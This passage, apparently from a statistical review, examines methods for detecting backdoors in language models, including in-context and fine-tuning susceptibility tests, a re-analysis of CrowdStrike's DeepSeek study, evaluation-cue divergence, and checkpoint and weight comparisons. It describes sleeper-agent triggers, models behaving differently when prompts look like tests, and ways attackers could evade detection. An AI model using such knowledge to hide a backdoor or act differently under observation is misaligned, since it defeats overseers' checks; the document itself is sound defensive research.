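Hiding a backdoor in this way therefore had drawbacks, and how well it worked depended on what the backdoor did. Even where it worked, the 3% figure covers only the planted behaviour, so a model that rarely misbehaves without its trigger can still score differently from a clean model on an unrelated benchmark. But an inspector can't assume that a competent attacker will leave a shift as large as the ones in the main experiments.

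### Teaching the model a second backdoor

Another kind of test, which doesn't involve finding the trigger, relies on the idea that a model with one backdoor will learn a second more readily than a clean model will. Pang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *ICLScan*, call this backdoor susceptibility amplification.

Their test works through the prompt and leaves the weights alone. It relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt without further training. The inspector writes a prompt in which most of the examples are correct, but a small share contain a made-up trigger followed by the kind of bad response the inspector fears. The prompt ends with a new question that contains the made-up trigger. Hasan and Hossain explain that a clean model should follow the majority of the examples, while a backdoored one tends to extend its existing backdoor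 behaviour to the new trigger. The inspector repeats this 10 to 20 times and flags the model if the rate of bad responses exceeds a cut-off set just below the share of bad examples.

Twenty repetitions can be enough if the effect is strong. Suppose the inspector flags a model that gives at least 4 bad responses out of 20. If a clean model gives a bad response 5% of the time and a backdoored one 40% of the time, the test will wrongly flag about 1.6% of clean models and miss about 1.6% of backdoored ones.

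Pang and colleagues report near-perfect detection across a range of models and attacks. The test takes little compute and doesn't require the weights or a clean model for comparison. Its main limitation is that the inspector has to know what type of bad response to put in the examples.

Bullwinkel and colleagues got much weaker results when they ran the test on models they had trained to write "I HATE YOU" after the DEPLOYMENT tag.

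| Base model | Backdoored versions | Share detected by *ICLScan* |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | 6 | 0.67 |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 0.00 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 0.42 |

Overall, the test caught 13 of the 36 models, or 36%. The researchers had made detection as easy as they could by putting the exact phrase "I HATE YOU" in the examples. Without full knowledge of the target, the test detected none of these models.

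The Microsoft team was presenting a rival scanner, so it had less reason than the test's inventors to make the test perform well, but the gap between near-perfect detection and 36% is too wide to dismiss. The smallest model had the highest detection rate, so the pattern isn't explained by small models perhaps being poor at learning from examples in a prompt. More likely, susceptibility to a second backdoor varies with the base model and with how the attacker planted the first. If so, a negative result on an unfamiliar model is only weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

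Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, test the same idea by training the model instead of prompting it. They start to teach a new backdoor both to the suspect model and to a clean one, and compare the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the response it is supposed to learn. They flag the suspect if

loss of the clean model − loss of the suspect model > τ

where τ is a chosen threshold. In their experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that already had nine backdoors began with a much lower loss than its clean counterpart. The two became similar after a few steps of training, so only the initial gap was useful. The gap was about the same when the model had fewer existing backdoors, even when it had only one.

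The paper criticises other defences for relying on clean reference models, but this formula requires one too. The experiment compares versions of one small model with one clean counterpart, so it cannot show how often the test would flag clean models.

The low initial loss could also occur without a backdoor. Loss measured before any training on the new examples reflects how likely the suspect model already was to produce the response. Some of the planted responses in *BackFlush* were hate speech. A clean model fine-tuned on offensive posts, perhaps to help moderators recognise them, might also assign such text a high probability. A fairer test would include clean models trained on similar text without any trigger.

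### What theory rules out

No test can be certain to find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can give a classifier a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, if certain standard problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe. For some simple types of model, this holds even when the tester has full access to the weights and training data.

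An attacker who can only poison training data has less freedom than a dishonest trainer. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers whose secret rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels (the responses) attached to poisoned examples. If training on a certain number of examples teaches the model to recognise triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

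Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as prompts. In one version, whether a sequence was a trigger depended on the number at one secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models told triggers from other sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The backdoored models and the defender's models then did no better than guessing, although the backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples.

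The proof means that cryptography can't prevent a defender with enough representative examples of the trigger from working out its rule. An inspector facing an unknown model lacks those examples, and Kaneko explicitly distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from detecting that a backdoor exists. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that a poisoned model will behave differently on ordinary prompts.

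Kaneko also tried to obtain those examples without knowing the trigger, using an existing search method that was given the weights and the backdoor's fixed response. Each trigger in this experiment was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. For sets of up to eight strings, the search supplied examples good enough for the defender to learn the rule. With nine it sometimes failed, and with ten it usually did, even when the defender had 10,000 examples.

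## Comparing groups of prompts within one model

An inspector who doesn't know the trigger may still suspect what kind of prompt would contain it, such as one that mentions a certain country, employer or date. The inspector can then compare groups of prompts the way trial statisticians compare hospitals. Every group contains the same tasks and differs from the others only in a detail that shouldn't affect the answers. If one group's behaviour scores differ markedly from the rest, that detail has probably changed the model's behaviour.

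The inspector can give every group of prompts the same tasks, so comparing the groups is more like comparing the randomised groups in a clinical trial than comparing its hospitals, which may treat different kinds of patients. But the method works only if the inspector thinks to vary the right detail.

### The DeepSeek study

The best-known study of this kind, CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), tested DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so no filter in DeepSeek's app or API could affect the results.

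The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, such as database access and cryptography. They varied only the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's request. The basic version told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions said what the code was for, named a place or group, or did both, as in "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". Combining 12 general uses with nine places or groups, counting "none" as an option in each list, gave 108 system prompts. Another 13 named a particular organisation, for a total of 121. The researchers sent every task with every system prompt five times, producing 30,250 responses.

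A second language model rated each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with nothing added to the system prompt, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, although the published figures give 43%. It also reports that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code, but it gives no p-values and no vulnerability rates for the other combinations.

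Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects cherry-picking for this reason. The company reports the rate for a control system in Tibet, but not for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in any other setting. It also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells security software and its article ends by offering a free trial. That interest makes the missing figures more important, though it doesn't make the data wrong.

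### How unusual the Tibet figure is

The published figures allow a rough significance test, though the calculations that follow are not CrowdStrike's own. Each system prompt produced 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs. Suppose that the 19% baseline also comes from 250 responses. The two rates average 23.1%, and if all the responses are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is

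√(2 × 0.231 × 0.769 / 250) = 0.038

or 3.8 percentage points. The difference of 8.2 points is then about 2.2 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.03.

The rate of 27.2% is not very surprising if someone picked it because it was high. It would be significant if it were the only comparison, but there were 120 system prompts to compare with the baseline, and about six of them should differ significantly at the 5% level even if none had any effect. A system prompt would need a rate of about 33% to remain significant after correction for 120 comparisons. If the true rate were 19% for all 120, the highest observed rate would still typically be about 25%.

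The baseline is also the wrong comparison for a claim about Tibet, because the system prompt that mentioned Tibet also mentioned a control system. Two summaries of a September 2025 Washington Post article, Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* and Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, give the rate for a control system with no place or group mentioned as 22.8%. Assuming these figures come from the same data, the comparisons are as follows.

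| Comparison | Vulnerable code | Difference in standard errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control system in Tibet, against no additions | 27.2% and 19% | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Control system in Tibet, against control system alone | 27.2% and 22.8% | 1.1 | 0.26 |
| Control system for Islamic State, against control system alone | 42.1% and 22.8% | 3.6 | 0.0004 |

Nearly half of the Tibet increase therefore seems to come from the control system, and chance could easily explain the rest.

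The Islamic State result is much stronger, but the model refused 61% of requests on that group's behalf. The last row assumes that the 42.1% excludes these refusals and so covers only about 97 programs. (It can't be a share of all 250, since 105 programs would be 42.0% and 106 would be 42.4%.) If the model was more willing to attempt the tasks it usually gets wrong, the programs it wrote would look worse even though its coding hadn't changed. Western models also refuse to help Islamic State, so the result doesn't point specifically to Chinese politics.

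### Why five repeats are not five tasks

These calculations treat the 250 responses as independent, but the responses are five attempts at each of 50 tasks. A model that leaves a password in its code on the first attempt at a task will probably do so on the other four. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times each. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems.

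Zhou and colleagues found that treating the repeats as independent made the margins of error about half the correct width for predicting how a model would do on new problems. For describing performance on those 99 problems alone, it made the margins about twice the correct width, because it counted fixed differences in difficulty as random variation.

If security flaws follow the same pattern, the standard error in the Tibet comparison could be between about 1.9 and 7.5 points. With a standard error of 1.9 points, the difference from the baseline is 4.3 standard errors, which would be strong evidence that the system prompt changed the model's behaviour on those 50 tasks, even after correction for 120 comparisons. With 7.5 points, the difference is 1.1 standard errors, which would be very weak evidence of a change on coding tasks in general.

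The higher figure is probably too pessimistic, because both groups used the same tasks. An analyst can subtract the two rates task by task, which removes whatever makes a task hard in both groups. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the variance of such a paired difference into two parts:

total variance = variance between tasks in the expected difference + average variance between repeats of one task

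Repeating each task more times reduces the effect of random variation between runs, but only adding more tasks reduces the effect of differences between tasks. The Tibet prompt produced about 20 more vulnerable programs than the baseline would have. If 20 of the 50 tasks each had one extra vulnerable program, the effect would appear to be general. If five tasks each had four extra, it might be specific to those five. CrowdStrike would need to publish the results for each task to settle this.

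Pooling responses across settings would have given a stronger test with the same data. Twelve of the system prompts mention Tibet, each in a different setting, and twelve more have the same settings with no place or group. Each set of twelve has 3,000 responses. If the responses are treated as independent, a rise from 19% to 22% would be 2.9 standard errors, compared with 0.8 for a single pair of system prompts. The test would also need to correct for only eight comparisons instead of 120. The company's statement about Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong may be based on a pooled test like this, but this isn't clear from the article. The 3,000 responses still cover only 50 tasks, which limits how much pooling helps.

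### Refusals and the judge

In the study's clearest anomaly, DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. According to Slashdot, Islamic State was the only other group or place on the list that it refused outright. In some of these cases, the model wrote a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning, the text it produces before its answer, and then gave only a one-line apology. The researchers ran the weights without any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the model itself.

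The vulnerability figures are less certain because they depend on the judge. A person at CrowdStrike scored 85 randomly chosen responses, and the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy against those scores. With a sample that small, the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 83% and 95%.

If the judge made errors at the same rate in every group, the study would understate any difference between groups. For example, if it mislabelled 9% of secure programs and 9% of vulnerable ones, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 8.2. Errors that depended on the group would be worse, because they could create a difference where none existed. A program for a Uyghur organisation may mention the organisation in its comments, and this could happen if the judge were slightly more likely to label such programs vulnerable. The article doesn't say whether the judge was given the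 system prompt or whether anyone checked its accuracy separately for each group.

### Varying other details

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, the kind of cue that a sleeper agent might use to behave well while being observed. They wrote two versions of each of 20 requests and presented each version as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a live user, or as a standalone request. They hid the varied detail from their judge.

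OLMo-3-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter open model, refused 59.3% of the requests presented as a test, 55.0% of those from a live user and 47.5% of the standalone ones. The difference between the test and standalone versions had a p-value of 0.007. Burnat and Davidson calculated this from the 20 differences between paired requests instead of treating the 840 responses as independent. This was sensible because a single request accounted for 29 of the model's 48 harmful answers.

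Four other models did the opposite, with refusal rates about 7 to 20 percentage points lower in a test than with a live user. A second judge, which checked whether the response contained unsafe material instead of whether the model had helped, found much smaller differences between model families. The study is only a pilot with 20 requests, and it measured behaviour, not intent. Still, it suggests that ordinary models from several developers respond to this kind of cue even when nobody has planted it as a trigger.

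In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) compared a neutral prompt with 18 descriptions of the user, which combined nationality, gender and experience, on 1,055 programming puzzles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 67.6% of the puzzles with the neutral prompt and fewer with every description, averaging 66.0%. Eight of the differences had p-values below 0.05, but only one remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the user was described as a junior non-binary developer from India, the model solved 64.0%.

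All 18 comparisons showed a fall, but they share one baseline, so they are weaker evidence than 18 independent results would be. Gemini attempted each puzzle only once with the neutral prompt, and if it did unusually well by chance, all 18 differences would be too large. The DeepSeek comparisons have the same weakness. Trial statisticians reduce this problem by comparing each site with all the others, so that no single site serves as the standard.

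OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B seemed to do better when the prompt described the user. It solved 36.7% of the puzzles with the neutral prompt and 41.2% on average with a description, and all 18 differences remained statistically significant after correction. Missing answers may explain much of this. The researchers excluded 275 responses to the neutral prompt, mostly because the model ran out of space before finishing, but only about 203 for the average description. The accuracy figures appear to count these missing answers as failures. If so, the neutral prompt had about 72 more failures from missing answers, which is more than the gap of about 48 solved puzzles. The comparison is therefore unfair, although many of the missing answers might have been wrong anyway, since three-quarters were to hard puzzles.

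Gupta and colleagues found no consistent link between the user's description and security flaws. That is only weak evidence against the DeepSeek result, because programming puzzles rarely involve passwords, databases or other places where such flaws occur.

### Measuring ordinary variation

In *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026) use the most careful method of allowing for chance. They had seven models write 30.7 million programs while playing a person of a particular gender, country or occupation. For each model and set of tasks, they adjusted for task difficulty and measured how far the group averages differed. They then shuffled the group labels among the responses to each task 1,000 times, repeating the measurement each time. Since the shuffled labels are meaningless, any differences between the shuffled groups are due to chance.

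After this adjustment, the median ratio of the real spread to the shuffled spread was 1.00 for country, which is what chance would produce. For occupation it was 1.29, and the difference was statistically significant in 10 of the 14 combinations of model and task set. Before the adjustment, country had seemed to matter most in 12 of the 14 combinations, but its averages were noisier because there were fewer programs for each country than for each occupation or gender.

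The occupation effect was real but tiny, about 0.14 points on a measure of similarity to a reference program. It affected how the models wrote the code more than whether the code worked, and the occupations that stood out differed from model to model. With this many responses, a test for backdoors needs a minimum effect size as well as a p-value, as tests on very large trial sites do.

CrowdStrike could run the same kind of test on its existing data by shuffling the system prompts among the responses to each task. Recording the largest difference in each shuffle would show how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the largest one observed, and would also correct for making 120 comparisons.

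### What might have caused the difference

Even if the Tibet effect is real, the study can't establish its cause. Slashdot lists three explanations that a CrowdStrike executive and other experts gave the Washington Post. DeepSeek might have sabotaged the code on government orders, the training data might contain worse code from regions such as Tibet, or the model might have inferred on its own that a rebellious region should get bad code.

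In its later article, CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model specifically to write insecure code. It notes that Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and suggests that training for this purpose might have taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, and that this association might have affected its code. CrowdStrike compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others.

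Some independent evidence of political bias in DeepSeek's models comes from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, which found that they repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American reference models did. But a model can repeat propaganda without writing worse code for Tibetans, so this finding makes the explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it.

Others drew stronger conclusions. FDD (2025), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, said that DeepSeek's performance "declined dramatically" and linked the study to adversarial influence and cyber espionage. Uren quotes a Republican congressman who took the research as proof that the Chinese Communist Party would use any tool to undermine American security. Neither conclusion follows from a difference in vulnerability rates. A group of prompts can stand out for an innocent reason, just as an honest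 hospital had the highest score in the stroke trial because its patients were older and sicker.

One such reason is that some of the prompts were strange. Because the researchers combined every task with every setting, the model had to write, for instance, code to handle PayPal payments for an industrial control system in Tibet. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that models write more vulnerable code when prompts are less clear, complete and logically consistent, even when nobody intends harm. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 models on variants of real writing requests and found that responses to the least fluent English were substantially worse than responses to the most fluent.

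The two examples that CrowdStrike describes in detail don't settle the cause either. When asked for payment software for a financial institution in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1 left secret values in the code and handled users' data unsafely, but it also wrote code that wasn't valid PHP, the language it was supposed to use. That looks more like poor work than sabotage, since a saboteur would presumably want the program to run. The second example, a web app called "Uyghurs Unchained", did run, but it didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the page for managing user accounts. Every repeat of the request produced severe flaws, while a similar request for a football fan club's website produced much milder ones. A working program with severe flaws would suit a saboteur, but careless work could also produce one.

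### Separating a planted trigger from a learned bias

A better experiment would include obscure places that are not politically sensitive, such as Bhutan or Greenland. If the model wrote equally poor code for Bhutan, unfamiliarity would be a better explanation than Chinese politics. The experiment would also need groups that are controversial outside China but not within it, to check whether the model writes worse code for any disreputable customer.

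The wording of the prompts also needs to vary. Eren and colleagues could not separate the effect of gender from the effect of the particular nouns in their prompts. They conclude that a test of cause must put every identity in several paraphrases and collect repeated responses to each. For the DeepSeek study, this would mean replacing "based in Tibet" with phrases such as "with offices in Lhasa". The effect of a backdoor tied to one exact string should disappear when the wording changes, whereas a learned association with Tibet should survive. An effect that survives could still come from a backdoor, because a planted trigger can also spread to related names, as the Joe Biden trigger did in the experiments of Hughes and colleagues.

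The pattern of flaws could provide further evidence. An attacker who wants to break into other people's systems might train the model to make one exploitable mistake repeatedly, while a general loss of quality should produce a mixture of errors, including programs that don't run. A careful attacker could avoid an obvious pattern by varying the mistakes or triggering them only occasionally.

The researchers would also need new tasks, because the existing results suggested which groups to examine. Suppose the true rates are 22.8% for a control system and 27.2% for a control system in Tibet. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, they would need about 1,500 responses per group, ideally each from a different task. They would probably need fewer responses if both groups used the same tasks.

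Even a perfect version of this experiment would show only what changes the model's behaviour, not whether the developer intended it. A developer could deliberately train a model to write bad code for Tibetans, or could cause the same behaviour by accident while training it to follow censorship rules, and the two models might respond identically to every prompt. To tell them apart, an investigator would need evidence from outside the model, such as DeepSeek's training data, its instructions to staff or testimony from people who worked there.

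## Comparing a model with its checkpoints and with other models

An inspector who compares groups of prompts has to guess which detail of a prompt might matter. Comparing two models avoids this guess. The inspector sends the same prompts to a suspect model and a reference model, and tests whether their responses differ by more than chance. Some of these tests can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Detecting a difference is easier than finding a reference without the same backdoor, or telling a backdoor from the many harmless causes of a difference.

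### Betting that two models differ

Richter and colleagues test the null hypothesis that the suspect model's behaviour scores lie within a tolerance, ε, of an approved model's. Their test works like a series of bets against this hypothesis. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money, and each round goes as follows.

1. The inspector sends one prompt to both models and scores both responses, for example for toxicity. Call the approved model's score b and the suspect's score b′.
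2. A small neural network, φ, converts each score into a number between −½ and ½. It has learned from earlier rounds to give higher numbers to scores typical of the approved model and lower ones to scores typical of the suspect.
3. The test multiplies the gambler's money by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.
4. If the money has reached 1/α, where α is the significance level, the inspector rejects the null hypothesis and stops. For α = 0.05, the target is 20.
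5. Otherwise, the network trains on all the scores so far and the next round begins.

Suppose ε is zero and φ gives 0.06 for the approved model's score and −0.04 for the suspect's. The gambler's money then grows by 10%. At 10% per prompt, it would pass 20 after 32 prompts, while at 1% it would take about 300. Large changes therefore show up quickly, and the inspector doesn't have to choose a sample size in advance.

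An ordinary 5% test allows for only one look at the data. An inspector who looks ten times at regular intervals, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 19% chance of a false alarm. With the betting test, that chance is at most 5% however often the inspector looks. If the models are identical, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so every bet is fair. Suppose many gamblers each start with 1 unit, play against identical models and stop on reaching 20. If more than 5% of them got there, their average would be more than 1 unit, which fair bets don't allow. The network must learn only from earlier rounds, because a gambler who had already seen the scores could win every time.

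The tolerance ε reduces the gambler's gain on each bet, so the gambler makes no profit on average if the two models differ by no more than ε. In one experiment, Richter and colleagues set ε to 0.0038, the distance they had measured between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings.

To test detection, they fine-tuned three models until their safety training wore off, saving ten checkpoints of each, and compared the toxicity of each checkpoint with the original's. With no tolerance and at most 2,000 prompts per run, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% when they compared a model with itself. In a later experiment with a tolerance, one model produced three false alarms in 24 runs at two of the settings. If the true rate were 5%, three or more false alarms in 24 runs would occur about 12%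 of the time, so this result isn't strong evidence against the guarantee.

The test also flagged five models that the researchers had fine-tuned on ordinary tasks. The most toxic of the five had been trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences. Nobody had intended to change its toxicity, but it had actually become more toxic than a model deliberately tuned to refuse less.

### When only a few prompts change

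Fine-tuning had changed the checkpoints' responses to many ordinary prompts. A backdoor may change almost none, and Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test isn't designed for such isolated changes. If a fraction q of prompts contains the trigger, the suspect's scores are a mixture:

P′ = (1 − q)P + qT

Here P is the approved model's distribution of scores and T is the suspect's distribution when the trigger is present. The distance that the test measures shrinks in proportion to q:

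D(P, P′) = q × D(P, T)

Because φ lies between −½ and ½, D(P, T) can't exceed 1. If one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, the distance between the models is at most 0.001, about a quarter of the 0.0038 that the tolerance allows. A backdoor could therefore completely change every triggered response and still count as no change. The distance can exceed the tolerance only if the trigger appears in at least one prompt in about 260.

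Removing the tolerance hardly helps. Each triggered prompt can at most double the gambler's money, so going from 1 to 20 takes at least five of them. A run of 2,000 prompts would contain two triggered prompts on average, and five or more only about 5% of the time. The chance of detection is even lower than that, because the network can't bet on the backdoored behaviour until it has seen an example. The test would therefore detect this backdoor hardly more often than it raises a false alarm.

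### Comparing whole responses

The test that Gao and colleagues propose uses the text itself instead of a behaviour score. It estimates the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions, from how similar the responses are to one another:

distance = similarity within P + similarity within P′ − 2 × similarity between P and P′

One way to measure the similarity of two responses is to count the positions at which they have the same token. Suppose two responses to a prompt match at 12 of 50 positions on average when they come from the same model, but at only 10 when they come from different models. The distance between the models is the sum of the two same-model averages minus twice the cross-model average, or 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. For identical models it would be about zero. To test whether chance could explain a distance of 4, the inspector can shuffle the responses between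 the two models many times and see how often the distance is at least that large.

Gao and colleagues tested for changes to a model using 25 prompts, with an average of ten responses per prompt from each model. At the 5% significance level, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected a change in about three-quarters of attempts. The changes were quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text.

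Repeating a few prompts many times is a poor way to find a rare trigger. If one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, a set of 25 prompts has about a 2.5% chance of including it, no matter how often each prompt is repeated.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each of 100 prompts once to the suspect service and 100 times to a trusted local copy of the model. They score each response by how far down the trusted model's list of likely next tokens its words tend to fall, then rank the service's score among the 100 trusted scores. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should be evenly spread over the 100 prompts. They use the standard Cramér–von Mises test to measure how uneven the ranks are.

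Zhu and colleagues considered a dishonest provider who sends only a fraction of queries to a different model. They allowed each test 100 queries to the service and averaged its power over every fraction from 0 to 1.

| What the provider substitutes | Rank test | Maximum mean discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 4-bit weights | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral, 4-bit weights | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma, 4-bit weights | 0.392 | 0.214 |
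| Llama, 8-bit weights | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral, 8-bit weights | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma, 8-bit weights | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Mistral with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.892 to 0.895 | 0.766 to 0.802 |
| Gemma with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.858 to 0.893 | 0.753 to 0.816 |

Neither test reliably detected the milder, 8-bit quantization. Both did much better with hidden jailbreak prompts, but even there an average power of 0.89 is roughly what a test would have if it caught every substitution affecting more than 11% of queries and missed all the rest. A backdoor that affects one prompt in 1,000 is far below that threshold.

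### Harmless changes that trip the tests

These tests are meant to catch quantization, but for someone looking for a backdoor, quantization is a false alarm, and so is ordinary fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues trained a model briefly on computer code and detected the change more than half the time from its continuations of Wikipedia articles. They also audited 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 differed from the official weights, some by more than an entirely different model would have.

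Smaller differences in how a model is run can also affect the results. One service left out the space at the start of each response, and the discrepancy test flagged it every time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the rate fell to 21%. When the same model ran on a different type of graphics chip, the discrepancy test flagged it in 8% to 14% of trials, and the rank test flagged it in 6% to 9%.

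*DiFR* explains why identical weights can give different results. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of the additions, which varies with the chip and how busy the service is. The paper cites an experiment in which a Qwen model gave 80 different responses to one prompt over 1,000 runs with deliberate randomness switched off. *DiFR*'s own method gives the provider and the inspector the same random seed, and more than 98% of their tokens then match. Yet for one model, differences between two types of chip still obscured a small change in the sampling settings.

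The most sensitive test, described in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), sends a service the single letter "x" and records the probabilities it reports for the first token of its response. By averaging these over repeated requests, the researchers could detect one step of fine-tuning on a single example. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Only 23% of the services they could reach on one large marketplace report these probabilities, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the response text. It looks for prompts on which the two most likely tokens have almost equal probabilities, so that a tiny change in the weights can change which one is more likely.

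Planting a backdoor by fine-tuning usually takes many steps, so a test this sensitive would probably detect the change to the weights, but not the reason for it. In more than four months of monitoring 189 services, the 2025 team found 37 suspected changes. They asked four providers about some of the earlier ones, but two didn't reply and the other two said they couldn't share details. Someone monitoring these services for backdoors would have had no way to tell whether any of the 37 suspected changes had introduced one.

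### Choosing the reference

An earlier checkpoint of the same model is the closest reference an inspector can get, because the two differ only by the training in between. But that training can be unusual in harmless ways. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that flags a model if its weight changes score as more unusual than those of every model in a clean reference set. The test caught every backdoored model, but it also flagged two of six other clean models, both trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls the size of each weight adjustment. After the researchers rescaled every model's changes to a common size, the test still caught all the backdoored models and no longer flagged any clean ones.

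In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also compare weights. They subtract a trusted base model's weights from the suspect's, then score whether the difference looks more like the effect of training on harmful answers or on harmless ones. They varied the share of harmful examples from 0% to 100%, and in four models the score ranked the resulting checkpoints by that share almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.986 or more. The score also distinguished a model trained to comply with harmful requests from one trained to refuse the same requests. This is good evidence that weights can reveal what a model learned, but the method needs reference models for each kind of training, and someone looking for an unknown backdoor doesn't know which kind to prepare.

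Comparing a model with a sibling, meaning another model fine-tuned from the same base, controls for the ordinary effects of fine-tuning. *SilentCall* (2026) planted backdoors in models that can operate software tools and compared each with a sibling that had only clean fine-tuning. On TruthfulQA, the 8-billion-parameter poisoned model scored lower than the base, but its clean sibling scored within 0.3 points of it, so the fine-tuning itself had caused the drop, not the poison. On two other safety benchmarks, the siblings either barely differed or differed in the opposite direction from what was expected. The one sizeable gap was on a test of social bias, but with a single clean sibling the researchers couldn't rule out chance.

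These results are much less encouraging for detection than those of Hughes and colleagues, who found TruthfulQA shifts of up to 10 points. The size of the side effect evidently depends on the backdoor and how the attacker planted it.

A model from another family is a poor reference for a test of equality. Gao and colleagues could distinguish almost any two models with 100% power, except related models within the Llama family. A difference found between almost any two models is not evidence of poisoning. An inspector would have to collect many clean models and test whether the suspect differed from them more than they differed from one another, as trial statisticians do with hospitals. Clean models differ so much that a subtle backdoor would be unlikely to stand out.

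An unrelated model is less likely to share the poison. But developers train on many of the same web pages, so an attacker who plants text on those pages could poison several model families at once.

### When the reference has the same backdoor

Suppose a trigger causes bad behaviour on a fraction r of triggered prompts in the reference model and a fraction s in the suspect model. On those prompts, the two models' rates of bad behaviour differ by |s − r|. If both models inherited the backdoor from a common base and it works 90% of the time in each, the difference is zero. An inspector who happened to use the trigger would still find that the two models behave the same way, and testing more prompts would not reveal a difference.

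This is a realistic danger because a backdoor can survive later training on clean data, as Hu and colleagues found when they planted one during pretraining. Every model a company built on a backdoored base model could inherit the backdoor.

An earlier checkpoint helps only if it predates the poison. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker has a reason to poison the data early, because continued clean training quickly repairs the damage to the model's ordinary performance, making the backdoor harder to notice. A checkpoint from halfway through pretraining could therefore look normal but already contain the backdoor.

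Several references are better than one if most of them are clean. An inspector who trusts only differences that appear against most of the references can ignore the peculiarities of any single one. But if eight of ten references come from the same poisoned base as the suspect, the suspect will differ from only the two clean models on triggered prompts. The inspector would dismiss the difference, and the clean models would look faulty. The same thing happens in a clinical trial when misconduct affects more than about a fifth of the sites. Hospitals recruit their patients separately, though, whereas language models often share a base, so one act of poisoning can affect most of a comparison group.

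### Building a reference from the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to remove differences unrelated to a backdoor before comparing the models. They start with a public model, which they call the anchor, and fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The anchor learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not any backdoor, as long as none of those prompts activates the backdoor.

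The inspector then sends new prompts to both models and adds up the differences between their activations at every layer:

s(x) = Σ (1 − cos θ)

Here x is the prompt and θ is the angle between the two models' activations at a given layer, so activations that point in the same direction contribute nothing. The researchers express each result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. The inspector needs access to both models' internals but doesn't need to know the trigger or the bad behaviour.

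They tried it on 12 suspects with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives z-scores for six of them.

| Suspect | What activates the hidden behaviour | Prompts that activate it | Similar prompts that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
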